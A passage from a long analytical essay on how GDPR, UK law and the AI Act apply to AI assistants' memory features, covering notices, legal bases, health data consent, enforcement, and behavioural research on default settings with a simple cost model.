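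A user can still be surprised by memory months after signing up, even if the policy mentioned it. The Working Party accepts that long-standing users forget what they read at sign-up, and asks companies to consider reminders. It also acknowledges the tension between the GDPR's requirements to provide a lot of information and to keep it short. Its answer is a *layered notice*, in which a short first layer leads to the details. The first layer should contain the purposes, the company's identity, the user's rights, and whatever would affect the user most or surprise them. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-422/24* (2025) accepted a similar arrangement in the Stockholm case, where the transport company could put the most important information on a warning sign and the rest in an easily accessible place.

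An assistant should therefore explain its memory on the first screen, in a sentence or two, rather than deep in a policy. The Working Party warns that a layered notice is not just a set of nested pages that take several clicks to get through.

The guidelines also describe the *just-in-time notice*, which gives people specific information when it is most relevant. Their example is a web shop that explains, beside the telephone number box, that it needs the number only for delivery. An assistant could put a line below the recipes: "Saved for later conversations: you have diabetes. Delete". The guidelines classify settings pages and dashboards as "pull" notices because the user has to look for the information.

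The GDPR doesn't require a notice each time an assistant saves something, and the Working Party presents just-in-time notices as one option. Whether a company needs them depends on what its assistant saves. A clear sentence on the first screen and an easy-to-find memory page would probably be enough for a preference for short answers, but probably not for a diagnosis the user mentions while making dinner plans, because few people expect an assistant to keep that and the consequences of keeping it are greater.

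### What she can find out by asking

Researchers have used the right of access in Article 15 of the GDPR to obtain donated ChatGPT conversations. When a user requests her data, the company must normally send a copy within a month and tell her why it processes the data, who receives it, how long it is stored and, where the data did not come from her, its source. In a 2023 case against the Austrian authority, the Court of Justice held that the copy must be a faithful and intelligible reproduction of all the data. Under the EDPB's guidelines on access, this includes inferred data. A reply that contained a user's chats but left out the inference that she "is worried about complications of diabetes" would therefore be incomplete.

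The download button in an assistant's settings may give her less than that, since ChatGPT's current export apparently leaves out memory entries.

But access cannot replace a notice. It helps someone who already suspects that the assistant has kept something.

### Three legal bases for memory

Three of the six legal bases in Article 6 could realistically cover memory: a contract with the user, the company's legitimate interests, and consent. The others concern legal obligations, emergencies and public tasks.

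A company can rely on a *contract* if it needs the data to provide what the user has signed up for. This argument is strongest when a user pays for an assistant because it remembers her, or writes "remember that I cook for two", because storing the detail is then part of the service she asked for. It is much weaker for details she never asked the assistant to keep. In its 2023 ruling on Meta, the owner of Facebook, the Court of Justice held that processing must be objectively indispensable to the main purpose of the contract, and that being useful is not enough. It doubted that personalised content met this test on a social network. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all let users turn memory off and still get answers, which makes it hard to argue that memory is indispensable.

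A company can rely on *legitimate interests* to process personal data without asking permission if it has a lawful interest, needs the data to pursue it, and the person's interests do not outweigh its own. Making the product more useful can be such an interest. The case is strongest when an assistant remembers a harmless detail about a user's work, such as the programming language they use. The user benefits from the memory, is unlikely to be harmed by it, and can delete it. They also have a right to object.

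Her reasonable expectations count heavily in the balancing, though, and a novice doesn't expect an assistant to remember anything. A prominent notice therefore strengthens the company's legal basis as well as fulfilling its duty to inform. According to Helbing, a company cannot rely on an interest that its notice doesn't name.

*Consent* must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give. The strongest argument for relying on it is that memory is optional. A user who refuses can still get dinner ideas from the assistant, so the company can offer her a real choice, which an employer or a hospital often cannot. Consent also suits features that people don't expect, because they learn about the feature when they are asked. Its weakness is that people agree to things they haven't understood, and a beginner who has never seen an assistant use a memory has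 little basis for deciding.

Once a user withdraws consent, the company must stop the processing that relied on it. It must also erase the data if the user asks and no other legal basis covers it. OpenAI's "Don't mention this again" would not be enough to erase the data, since it leaves the original source in place.

For ordinary details, legitimate interests with a prompt notice seem the most natural legal basis, and a contract can cover what the user explicitly asks the assistant to keep. The company has to choose a basis and tell the user which one it relies on. Helbing explains that a notice has to match each purpose with its legal basis. If a policy lists every basis next to "providing and improving our services", the user can't tell whether she can withdraw consent, object, or do neither.

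### Why the diagnosis needs explicit consent

Even with a legal basis, companies may not process health data or other special category data unless one of the exceptions in Article 9 applies. There is no exception for contracts in general or for legitimate interests. One exception covers information that people have manifestly made public, but this doesn't include what a user writes to an assistant in a private chat. Another covers health care, but only under the responsibility of a professional bound to secrecy. That leaves *explicit consent*, which means the user has to agree in an express statement. The EDPB's guidelines on consent give the example of a screen with yes and no boxes next to a text that makes clear what the person is agreeing to.

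Her message about dinner is not such a statement. She mentioned diabetes so that the assistant would take it into account in its suggestions. She arguably agreed to that use, though a strict lawyer might doubt even this. She did not agree to let the company keep the diagnosis for later conversations, because consent covers only the purpose for which a person gives it. The request "Please remember that I have diabetes" expressly covers the diagnosis, so it could count as explicit consent if the company had already told her what remembering involves.

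OpenAI's current help page warns users that sensitive details they share can enter memory. The warning may help inform them, but continuing to type after reading it is not an express statement of consent. Anthropic's design is closer to what Article 9 requires, because Claude leaves sensitive topics out of memory until the user switches them on. However, one switch covers health, religion, politics and other topics, so a user who only wants Claude to remember her diabetes also lets it remember how she votes. Separate switches would let her allow only the topics she wants remembered.

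A user's messages may count as special category data even if she never names her illness. Case C-184/20, decided in 2022, concerned a Lithuanian law that required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published parts of the declarations online, which could include the name of a spouse or partner. A name is not special category data by itself, but the Court of Justice held that publishing the partner's name counts as processing such data, because a reader can deduce the official's sexual orientation from the two names together.

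On that reasoning, "no longer cooks with sugar and eats at regular hours" could be health data too. The Court went further in a 2024 case about a German pharmacy that sold medicines on Amazon. It treated customers' orders as health data even when the medicine needed no prescription and the buyer might have ordered it for someone else.

How far this reaches is unclear. Many people avoid sugar without being ill, and if every dietary habit counted as health data, even remembering a recipe could be restricted. The two cases concerned a published declaration and medicines, which point to a sensitive fact more directly than a cooking preference does. It would be sensible to judge the entry by what it reveals together with the rest of the profile. For example, the note about sugar is clearly about an illness if the profile also contains "tests blood sugar in the morning".

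### Consent and defaults

In *Planet49*, a German case from 2019, the Court of Justice held that a pre-ticked box does not give valid consent. Planet49 ran an online lottery, and its entry page had an already ticked box by which players agreed to cookies that tracked them for advertising. Consent requires an active step, and nobody can tell whether a player who left the box ticked had agreed to the cookies or had simply not read the text beside it.

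A memory switch that is on by default has the same flaw, because the woman's inaction doesn't show the company what she wants. UK law also requires a clear affirmative action. Google relies on consent for Gemini's Memory in the UK, where the setting is on by default. That consent can therefore only be valid if Google asks users to agree at some other point before the setting takes effect.

*Planet49* does not forbid a company to turn memory on by default if it relies on a legal basis other than consent. Article 25(2), on *privacy by default*, then allows the company to process, by default, only the personal data that each specific purpose requires. This applies to how much data it collects, what it does with the data, how long it keeps them and who can see them.

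Whether memory can be on by default depends on how the company describes its purpose. If the purpose is to answer the question about dinner, the assistant doesn't need to remember anything after it replies, so memory should be off by default. If the purpose is "to personalise future answers", memory is necessary almost by definition. A company could justify nearly any default with a broad enough purpose, which the GDPR tries to prevent by requiring purposes to be specific. "Suggesting recipes that suit what you have told us" is specific, and it would not justify adding the diagnosis to a web search for shoes.

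Even if a company may save something by default, Article 25(2) does not let it keep that information forever by default. A saved entry about a trip loses its purpose after the trip, and an entry about a cough loses its purpose once the cough has gone.

Under both Article 9 and Article 25, the assistant should not save the diagnosis until she has expressly agreed. For ordinary details, the law leaves companies a choice, which they should base on evidence of how defaults affect users.

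### What regulators have said and done

In January 2026, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a report on agentic AI, meaning assistants that carry out tasks with little supervision. Its chapter *Data protection and privacy risks* covers the situation in the diabetes example in general terms. An agent may infer special category data and use them even when its purpose is unrelated to them. The ICO wants organisations to assess beforehand whether this could happen. If it could, they need a legal basis and an Article 9 exception, and they must tell people about it. Alternatively, they can restrict the system technically so that it doesn't make such inferences.

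The ICO is doubtful about explicit consent for agents because people often have no genuine choice and the data flows are too complicated to explain or reverse. It makes an exception for services that work properly without sensitive data and offer more personalisation to those who want it. An assistant's memory fits that description well, but its data flows are still hard to reverse. In the *FORGETMENOT* audit, some details resurfaced after deletion.

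The chapter also says that organisations should not give an agent access to information just because it might be useful one day, and much of what assistants save as "useful context" may fail that test. People the ICO consulted warned that a wrong entry in an agent's memory can distort many later decisions. If the assistant had saved "has diabetes" after the woman asked about a recipe for a diabetic guest, every later meal plan would repeat the mistake. UK law requires companies to correct inaccurate data promptly, but somebody has to notice the error first.

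The ICO does not expect members of the public to supervise such systems, because they are unlikely to have the knowledge or skills. It therefore assigns much of the responsibility to suppliers before the product goes on sale. This weakens the position of a company that saves everything and tells users to change their settings if they object. However, the ICO's report is an analysis of emerging technology, and the ICO is still preparing a formal code of practice on AI. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published a guide to agentic AI in February 2026.

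The EDPB has made transparency under Articles 12 to 14 the subject of its coordinated enforcement action for 2026. Each year, national authorities examine one topic at the same time, by questioning organisations or opening formal investigations, and then combine their findings. These articles govern what a company must tell the woman about its use of her diagnosis, though the action isn't specifically about assistants.

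Enforcement against assistants has a poor record so far. In December 2024 the Italian authority, the Garante, announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024), the Garante found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis and had not been transparent enough with users. The Garante also ordered a six-month information campaign in the Italian media.

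The Court of Rome annulled the whole order on 18 March 2026. As the law firm ADVANT Nctm explains in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the court considered only the first of OpenAI's ten objections, that the Garante had no jurisdiction. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a main office in the EU answers mainly to that country's authority. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, nine months before the Garante decided the case. The Garante argued that the breaches predated this recognition, but the court held that it should still have handed the case to Ireland.

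The court did not rule on the substance of the Garante's decision, so the judgment doesn't clear OpenAI's privacy policy or its legal basis, and ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take up the allegations. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) is therefore misleading when it describes the ruling as overturning the decision's substance. Its subtitle also counts only "One Fine", which leaves out the €5 million fine that the Garante imposed in 2025 on Luka, the company behind Replika, over its legal basis and privacy policy.

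None of this would have settled how the law applies to memory. The Garante maintained that its case against OpenAI concerned breaches before 15 February 2024, and OpenAI had started testing memory with a few users on 13 February.

### Where the Digital Omnibus stands

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing parts of the GDPR through a package called the *Digital Omnibus*, which is not law. The member states' governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks between the institutions can begin only when the European Parliament has settled its own position. For its *Ranking* (2026), the campaign group noyb counted over 1,000 data-protection amendments in the Parliament. *Digitaler Omnibus*, a page on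 the German news site netzpolitik.org, still described the changes as planned on 17 November. Heads of government had asked for agreement by the end of 2026, which now looks very unlikely.

White reports that the governments' position keeps the GDPR's existing definition of personal data and drops the narrower one in earlier drafts. The most important change for memory is to the legal basis. noyb writes in *AI* (2026) that companies could generally rely on legitimate interests, without asking users for consent, whenever they process personal data "in the context of AI", and calls this a "digital expropriation". White describes the change much more mildly, mentioning clarifications and safeguards for training data. noyb is campaigning against the text, but if its reading is correct, companies would find it easier to save ordinary details by default, though users would keep their right to object.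 A broader legal basis under Article 6 would not by itself lift Article 9's prohibition on processing health data.

The Commission also wants to relax Article 13 so that organisations need not inform people who can be assumed to know already. EDRi warns that this would allow generic, delayed or missing information. The change should have little effect on assistants, because the Commission limited the exemption to organisations whose activity is not data-intensive. A later compromise, which Agence Europe describes in *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*, narrowed the exemption further by excluding employers and public authorities. Companies designing notices now should follow the current GDPR.

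### The AI Act's duty is a different one

The EU's AI Act, which is separate from data-protection law, has its own transparency rule in Article 50. Providers must design AI systems that talk to people so that, by the start of the first interaction, people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is already obvious. According to EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, the duties in Article 50 apply from 2 August 2026, and the recent simplification of the AI Act did not change that date.

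The rule protects people from mistaking a machine for a person. The woman asking for dinner ideas probably knows she is using an AI, but she doesn't know that it has saved her diagnosis. A line at the top of the chat such as "You are talking to an AI" could satisfy Article 50 without telling her anything about memory. Article 50 expressly leaves other transparency duties in place, so the company must still give her the information the GDPR requires.

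## Deciding whether memory starts on or off

Under Article 25(2) of the GDPR, a company has some room to choose whether memory starts on or off for ordinary details, such as how many people a user cooks for. It can't treat a switch that starts on as consent, though, because that would amount to a pre-ticked box. The choice matters because people tend to end up with whichever option is the default, which is known as the *default effect*. If that effect is strong, the company decides for most users whether the assistant remembers them.

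### Why people keep a default

Researchers have proposed that defaults influence decisions through three mechanisms, which can work together: ease, endorsement and endowment (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019, *When and why defaults influence decisions*).

Ease favors the default because changing a setting takes some effort and keeping it takes none. For a novice, most of that effort goes into finding out that the setting exists. On a paper form, the woman would at least see the box she leaves alone, but a memory switch sits behind a menu she has never opened. This mechanism predicts that she will keep whatever the company chose, and that moving the switch one tap closer will do little for her until she learns it is there.

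A default can influence people through endorsement, which means they take it as advice from whoever set it. They follow it less when they distrust that person or company. A beginner with no opinion about memory will probably follow it more readily than an expert. But users have to see the setting first, so endorsement applies to a screen at sign-up and hardly at all to a switch they never find.

The endowment effect means that people judge gains and losses against the current setting, and a loss weighs more than an equal gain. If memory starts on, a user who switches it off loses an assistant that knows her, while if it starts off, she gives up some privacy by switching it on. Neither loss amounts to much on her first day, because she has nothing stored and doesn't know about memory. After three months of recipes that suit her, she would probably find memory harder to switch off, so a company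 that first mentions it then should expect fewer refusals than one that mentions it on the first day.

All three mechanisms were developed mainly for people who face a choice, but many novices don't know they face one. Bellman, Johnson and Lohse, in *On site*, cite a survey in which 69% of American internet users did not know they had agreed to join email distribution lists.

### Pensions and health surveys

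The best-known evidence comes from pensions. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea, in *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), studied a large American company that changed its retirement plan in April 1998. Before the change, new employees had to sign up. Afterwards the company enrolled them automatically, with 3% of their pay going into the plan unless they declined. Among employees who joined after the change, 86% took part, compared with 49% of those who joined in the year before it. The company did not assign employees to the two groups at random, but both worked under otherwise similar terms, and the earlier group had had longer to sign up.

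*For Better or for Worse* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2001) also found that half of the automatically enrolled participants still had the plan's default savings rate and default fund after three years. On average, the low default rate roughly cancelled out the gain in savings from higher participation. An assistant's memory also has default settings, such as which topics it covers and how long it keeps information, and a user who is happy to have memory on may never look at them.

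In *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, Johnson, Bellman and Lohse (2002) tested a choice more like the one about memory. At the end of an online health questionnaire, they asked 277 people whether the researchers could contact them about further surveys. Some saw an empty box marked "Notify me about more health surveys", and 48.2% agreed by ticking it. Others saw an empty box marked "Do NOT notify me about more health surveys", and 96.3% agreed by leaving it empty.

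The two boxes differ in wording as well as in default, so a second experiment with 235 people tested the two effects separately. Participants chose between "Yes" and "No", with "Yes", "No" or neither already selected. When the option read "Notify me", 59.9% agreed if "No" was already selected, 89.2% if "Yes" was, and 88.5% if neither was. The default affected people who had used the internet for longer no less than others, so novices may not grow out of it. But every participant had just volunteered for a survey, and the six groups had only about 39 people each.

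A much larger repetition found almost none of this. *Defaults versus framing* (Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues, 2023) repeated the second experiment with 1,920 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay. Overall, 60.5% agreed when agreement was the default and 61.1% when it was not. With the "Notify me" wording alone, the default made a difference of 4.5 percentage points, compared with 29 in the original. The paper also repeated a well-known experiment on organ donation, where the default did matter, but less than in the original. In the repetition, 73.5% agreed to donate when donation was the default and 62.5% when it was not, compared with 82% and 42% in the original.

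The wording of the survey question mattered far more than its default. With neither answer preselected, 93.4% agreed to be notified when the option read "Notify me", but only 25.3% did when it read "Do NOT notify me", because three quarters clicked "Yes". Chandrashekar and colleagues treat this as a framing effect. A simpler explanation is that many people missed the "NOT". The text above the options asked whether they would be interested in further surveys, and most people who take paid surveys would say yes. In a parallel test offering information on organ donation, where interest was low, most people clicked "No" under both wordings. They seem to have answered the question in the introduction and ignored the label beside the buttons.

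Haste may explain some of the variation between studies. *The Limits of Defaults*, which combined four experiments with four pilot studies, found that defaults had a larger advantage when people had little time to decide and little or none when they had longer. Someone tapping through a sign-up screen to get to her dinner ideas is also deciding in a hurry. *Framing the Default* (2024) asked people about changing jobs and taking medication, and found that the default effect was weak or absent.

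### How much of the effect survives the dispute over nudges

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. In the studies with a yes-or-no outcome, making an option the default raised the share of people who ended up with it by an average of 27 percentage points. Across all the studies, the average effect was 0.68 standard deviations (written as *d*), a measure used to compare results on different scales. The results varied greatly. 46 of the 58 effects were clearly positive, ten were not clearly different from zero, and two were clearly negative.

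Jachimowicz and colleagues also had two trained coders rate how strongly each study's design would activate each mechanism. Defaults had more influence where they looked like a recommendation or like the status quo. The ratings for effort didn't predict a default's influence, but the team points out that the studies hardly varied effort, whereas real institutions do. Chile, for instance, first let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box and later required a notarised statement. Since opting out was easy in the studies, their average result can't be used to estimate how many people would find a memory switch three menus deep.

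A default is one kind of *nudge*, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves every option open. In 2022 researchers began a dispute about nudges in general that affects how far to trust that 27-point average. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, had combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.45, which they later corrected to 0.43. For defaults alone they found 0.62, close to the earlier figure for defaults. But they also found signs of *publication bias*, which arises when researchers or journals publish successes and leave failures unpublished, making the average of published results too high.

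*No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) used a statistical method that estimates how many results are missing and corrects for them, which lowered the average effect to 0.04. For nudges that change how options are arranged, the group that includes defaults, the average fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43. The data for this group favoured neither an effect nor its absence. When Maier and colleagues used only the most precise result from each study, the estimate for the group was 0.23 and the evidence favoured a real effect by about three to one. Neither number is an estimate for defaults alone, because the group also contains other techniques, such as changing the range of options.

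A second group of critics, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), also found average effects near zero after correcting for publication bias in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, but they still thought it reasonable to expect large and consistent effects from defaults. They based this exception on the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, so it adds no new evidence. That meta-analysis did check for publication bias, and one test suggested that the missing studies had larger effects, which would raise the average to 0.80. However, such tests don't work well when results vary as much as these do, and Jachimowicz and colleagues themselves advise caution.

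The corrections have their own problems. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) examines why they come out near zero when 91% of the published estimates are positive. The models assume that true effects spread symmetrically around their average. Because many published effects are small and positive, the models put the centre near zero and imply that many negative effects went unpublished. But the published results would look much the same if most nudges did a little good and a few did a lot, so they can't be used to tell which is true. Using a method without the symmetry assumption, Replication Index estimates an average of 0.37 for the positive results, with a wide range from 0.14 to 0.60.

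Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, object to averaging the effects of very different nudges. The studies being averaged range from text messages reminding teenagers to go to bed to larger portions of pasta in a canteen, so their mean is of little use to anyone planning a particular nudge. Simmons and colleagues cite organ donation defaults as a nudge that plainly works.

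Selective publication does inflate results, though, and government trials give an idea of how much. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* reports that the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos compared nudges in academic journals with 126 trials by two organisations that test nudges for governments. The journal nudges raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points on average, compared with 1.4 in the government trials. The comparison covered many kinds of nudge, so the 27 points for defaults should not be cut in the same proportion.

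The default effect is real, but probably smaller than 27 points when people can see the option and have time to think about it. The pension study suggests that it can be larger when keeping the default means doing nothing for months. A memory switch that a novice has never seen is more like the pension than the survey form. But none of these experiments tested a memory switch in an AI assistant, so applying them to one takes a good deal of judgement.

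### Comparing on, off and a forced choice

A company can start memory on, start it off, or make each new user choose before continuing. A simple model compares the three by the average harm to a user from ending up with the wrong setting, plus the effort of choosing.

- *w* is the share of users who want memory.
- *s* is the share who change a default they dislike.
- *h* is the harm to someone who has memory and doesn't want it.
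- *m* is the loss to someone who wants memory and doesn't have it.
- *c* is the cost of having to choose, in time and attention.
- *e* is the share who choose wrongly when they have to choose.

If memory starts on, it harms people who don't want it and don't turn it off, so the loss is (1 − *w*)(1 − *s*)*h*. If it starts off, people who want it and never turn it on miss out, so the loss is *w*(1 − *s*)*m*. A forced choice puts a burden *c* on everyone, and some people of both kinds choose wrongly, so the loss is *c* + *e*[*wm* + (1 − *w*)*h*].

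This example uses *s* = 0.2, *m* = 1, *c* = 0.1 and *e* = 0.1. All the inputs are invented, so the results show how the answer depends on them but can't be used to estimate how many real users want memory.

| Kind of topic | On | Off | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday (*w* = 0.8, *h* = 1) | **0.16** | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Sensitive (*w* = 0.3, *h* = 3) | 1.68 | **0.24** | 0.34 |
| Everyday, with greater harm (*w* = 0.8, *h* = 3) | 0.48 | 0.64 | **0.24** |

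For everyday topics, most people want memory and a mistake does little damage, so starting with it on causes the least trouble overall. For sensitive topics, few people want memory and mistakes hurt, so starting with it off is much better than starting with it on. In the last row, most people still want memory, but it harms the others badly enough to justify the trouble of asking everyone.

The choice between on and off doesn't depend on *s*, as long as *s* is the same in both directions. Starting on is better whenever (1 − *w*)*h* is less than *wm*. If 80% of users want memory, starting on is better as long as the harm, *h*, is less than four times *m*, the loss from missing it.

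The case for a forced choice depends heavily on *s*, the share of people who change a default they dislike. In this model, the gap between the shares who end up with memory when it starts on and when it starts off is 1 − *s*. The average gap in the meta-analysis is 27 points, which would put *s* at about 73%, far above the 20% in the table. If the critics are right and the true gap is smaller, *s* is higher still. With *s* at 0.73, starting on would have a loss of 0.16 in the last row, lower than that of the forced choice.

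But most of those people were looking at the option. Among novices who don't know about memory, 20% may be too high. A notice that reaches them raises *s*, and in the last row, starting with memory on becomes better than asking once more than 60% of the people who dislike memory switch it off. In such a case, a company should ask first unless its notice can get that many of them to do so.

A forced choice also needs a clearly worded question. In the last row, it stops being the best option if more than about 27% of people choose wrongly. The replication by Chandrashekar and colleagues probably exceeded that error rate. If the two wordings of its survey question didn't change what people wanted, at least one wording led 34% or more of people to the wrong answer. "Don't save details from my chats: Yes/No" could mislead people setting up an assistant in the same way.

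The model simplifies in two ways that matter for novices. It assumes that every user either wants memory or doesn't, but Johnson and colleagues argue that people often form such preferences only when asked. It also averages the harm, so a value of 3 could mean that unwanted memory bothers everyone moderately, or that it hardly bothers most people but does terrible damage to a few, such as a woman whose partner reads her screen. A company may reasonably give those few more weight than an average does.

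### Why usage figures don't show what people want

When memory starts on, most users may leave it on even if most don't want it, so a company can't infer from its records that most users want it. In the model, the share of users with memory on is then *w* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *s*). With *s* at 0.2, that is 96% if 80% of users want memory, and still 86% if only 30% do.

Low uptake is just as hard to interpret. If memory starts off, 16% would have it on in the first case and 6% in the second, and a company could wrongly conclude that hardly anyone is interested. In the early 2000s, Bellman and colleagues warned website owners that the right wording and default can almost guarantee the consent of nearly every visitor, but that a long list of people who have supposedly agreed may contain few valuable customers.

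A single uptake figure isn't enough to work out both *s* and *w*, so a company could start memory on for a random half of new accounts and off for the other half, for everyday topics only. The difference in uptake between the halves is 1 − *s*, and dividing the uptake in the "off" half by *s* gives *w*.

Figures from Johnson and colleagues provide a rough test of this method. With the "Notify me" wording, 89.2% agreed under one default and 59.9% under the other. That makes *s* about 0.71 and implies that about 85% wanted notifications, close to the 88.5% who agreed when there was no default. The groups were small, so the two percentages may be close partly by luck. The method fails if people find it easier to switch memory on than off, or if most of them have no preference until they have seen memory work.

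### The case for starting memory on

A novice who doesn't know that an assistant can remember won't look for the memory switch, whether memory starts on or off. For everyday topics, most of the loss from starting with memory off falls on novices who would have liked the feature but never found it. Turning memory off by default to protect beginners can therefore give experts the better product.

When Anthropic announced the August version of Claude's memory, it argued mainly that users would no longer have to repeat themselves. A user who mentions that a deadline has moved doesn't have to say so again in the next conversation, or even say "remember this". If Claude has an old name for her company, she can correct it in one place and Claude will have the right name in every later conversation. This may help beginners more than experts, since beginners don't know what background an assistant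 needs and won't think to supply it.

Starting with memory on also lets people see what it does before they decide whether to keep it, which helps because people find it hard to judge a feature they have never used. But this only works if they can tell when the assistant is using memory. If the woman just gets good recipes, she may think the assistant is clever in general, and if it suggests a sugarless cake for her nephew, she may think it is stupid. She also can't count on erasing everything if she decides against memory, because the *FORGETMENOT* audit found that some details resurfaced after deletion.

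The company's interests differ from the user's. The company may lose a customer who would have liked memory but doesn't have it. When memory is on for a user who didn't want it, most of the harm falls on her, and the company seldom hears about it. A company that considers only the effects on its own business will therefore underestimate that harm and start memory on too often, even if it doesn't intend to mislead anyone. The benefits that companies describe are real, but they justify starting memory on only where the harm is small.

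### How prompts can undo a protective default

A company that prefers memory on can also set it to off by default and then persuade users to turn it on. The law professor Lauren Willis argues in *When Nudges Fail* (2013) that this kind of persuasion limits defaults as a policy tool, and her main example is overdrafts. Since 2010, American banks have needed a customer's agreement before charging overdraft fees on cash withdrawals and one-off card payments. Banks that earned money from these fees urged customers to agree, and many did, including people who had the most to gain from the rule's protection.

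Willis concluded that a default won't last when firms oppose it and have access to the customer, and when customers find the decision confusing and are unsure what they want. All four conditions can apply to an AI assistant's memory setting. The assistant has better access than a bank because the user comes back every day and reads what it writes. It could suggest turning memory on just as she is explaining her diet for the fifth time, when memory is most appealing and she is least likely to think about who else might see her diagnosis.

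Willis's later article, *Why Not Privacy by Default?*, applies this to online tracking. She argues that proposals to protect people through a default rest on three assumptions: that people with weak or conflicted preferences will keep the default, that only those who truly want the alternative will opt out, and that firms which dislike the default will have to explain it to talk people out of it. She doubts all three. Too many people are likely to keep a default that allows tracking and to opt out of one that forbids it, and they may learn little in either case.

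The cost model assumed that only people who want memory turn it on. Suppose instead that a company prompts insistently about memory for sensitive topics, and that 80% of those who want it switch it on, but so do half of those who don't. The first group's loss nearly disappears, but the harm to the second raises the cost of starting with memory off from 0.24 to 1.11, more than three times the cost of a forced choice. Asking everyone once would be slightly better even if only 14% of those who don't want memory gave in. These inputs are invented, like the others, but they show why a company can't defend its design by pointing to the default alone.

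Prompts can be useful, because without one a novice who would benefit from memory may never hear of it. A prompt can inform her if it states what the assistant will keep and accepts her refusal. It wears her down if it returns every week or if its buttons favour one answer, as those on cookie banners often do. The headline *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence* suggests that at least one reporter no longer found the prompts informative.

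Willis proposes regulating what firms may do, because she thinks a motivated firm can defeat almost any default. That seems too pessimistic when the company chose the protective default itself, since it has less reason to undermine it. But companies change their minds, and a user can't be sure that an assistant that respects her setting this year won't prompt her to change it next year.

### Claude's split between everyday and sensitive topics

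On personal accounts, Claude's memory starts on for everyday topics and off for sensitive ones, which matches the least burdensome option in each of the first two rows of the table. With a single switch, a preference for short answers and a diagnosis would share a default that was wrong for one of them. The split also serves as a recommendation, because if the woman learns that Claude leaves health out unless she asks, she can infer that health is worth being careful about, which a beginner might not have considered.

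Some sensitive topics differ from the one in the table. Many people with diabetes who use an assistant to plan meals would probably like it to remember that they have diabetes. With *h* at 3 and the other inputs unchanged, asking is better than starting with memory off once more than 40% of people want memory, and starting with it on is better than starting with it off only above 75%. Asking is likely to be the best of the three options for an illness that affects what someone eats.

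Claude comes close to asking that question when it first leaves something sensitive out of memory and shows the user a notice. This takes users less effort than a forced choice at sign-up, because only people who have mentioned something sensitive have to think about it, and they have an example in front of them. Anthropic describes the notice as one-time, so it also avoids the repeated prompting that worries Willis. If the user ignores it, the protective setting stays in place.

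When a user turns the setting on, Claude does not go back and save what she said earlier. This limit is sensible because someone who agrees to have her diabetes remembered isn't thinking about everything else she has mentioned since she opened the account.

A split default works less well when the software mistakes sensitive remarks for everyday ones. If it misclassified one sensitive remark in ten, the average cost for sensitive topics in the model would rise from 0.24 to about 0.38. A company that adopts this default should therefore measure how often its software misses sensitive remarks and have it leave doubtful remarks out of memory.

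### The October change for organisations

Anthropic has extended its memory-on default to members of most organisations created from 31 October 2026. The default depends on when the organisation was first created, even if it later changed plans. Members of older organisations keep the earlier default, so the change doesn't switch memory on for people who joined under other terms.

Memory isn't on by default in organisations set up to comply with HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health records, or in those that use Claude's government platforms or Claude for Teachers. It also stays off for anyone who had already turned it off with the same account. An organisation's owners can make memory unavailable to everyone, but they can't turn it on for a particular person. Even where the owners allow sensitive topics, these stay off for each member until that member opts in.

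The usual case for memory is strong at work, where people return to the same projects and colleagues for months. But an employee may have more to lose from an unwanted entry than someone using an assistant at home. According to an Anthropic help page, owners can't view or edit a member's individual memories, but standard exports of conversation history include memory entries. An employee might not want a remark about a difficult manager in a file that her employer can request, even though the topic isn't sensitive in the way that health is. For a novice at work, the last row of the table may therefore be a better guide than the first. It would favour asking each member about memory when she joins.

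The change also lets Anthropic find out what members want. Organisations created in the weeks just before and just after 31 October are probably similar apart from the default, so Anthropic could roughly estimate *s* and *w* without a new experiment by comparing how many members have memory on in each group. It would have to leave out the excepted organisations and those whose owners disabled memory, and compare members who had used Claude for equally long, since the older group has had more time to find the switch.

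## Designing notices that users notice

If an assistant saves memories by default, the company depends on notices to reach users who don't want that. In the model of defaults, a notice helps by raising *s*, the share of users who change a setting they dislike. Users must see the notice, understand it and be able to act on it. In studies of phone permissions and webcam lights, most people didn't see the notice.

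### The attention weight

Most American shops leave sales tax off the price on the shelf and add it at the register. Shoppers know about the tax, but they don't see it while they choose. Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009), in *Salience and Taxation*, tested whether this matters at a supermarket in Northern California, where the tax was 7.375%. For three weeks in 2006 they attached a second tag to about 750 cosmetics, deodorants and hair accessories, showing the total with tax. Sales of the tagged products fell by 7.6% relative to other toiletries in the same aisle and to two similar stores, even though no price had changed.

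The economists express such results as a number, θ (theta), which works as an *attention weight*. It is the strength of people's reaction to a cost they don't see, divided by their reaction to the same cost when they do see it. At 0 they ignore the hidden cost, and at 1 they take it fully into account. A 1% price increase lowered sales of such products by about 1.59%, so a tax of 7.375% that everyone noticed should have lowered them by about 11.7%. The tags accounted for 7.6 of those 11.7 points, so only the remaining 35% of the reaction had been there without them:

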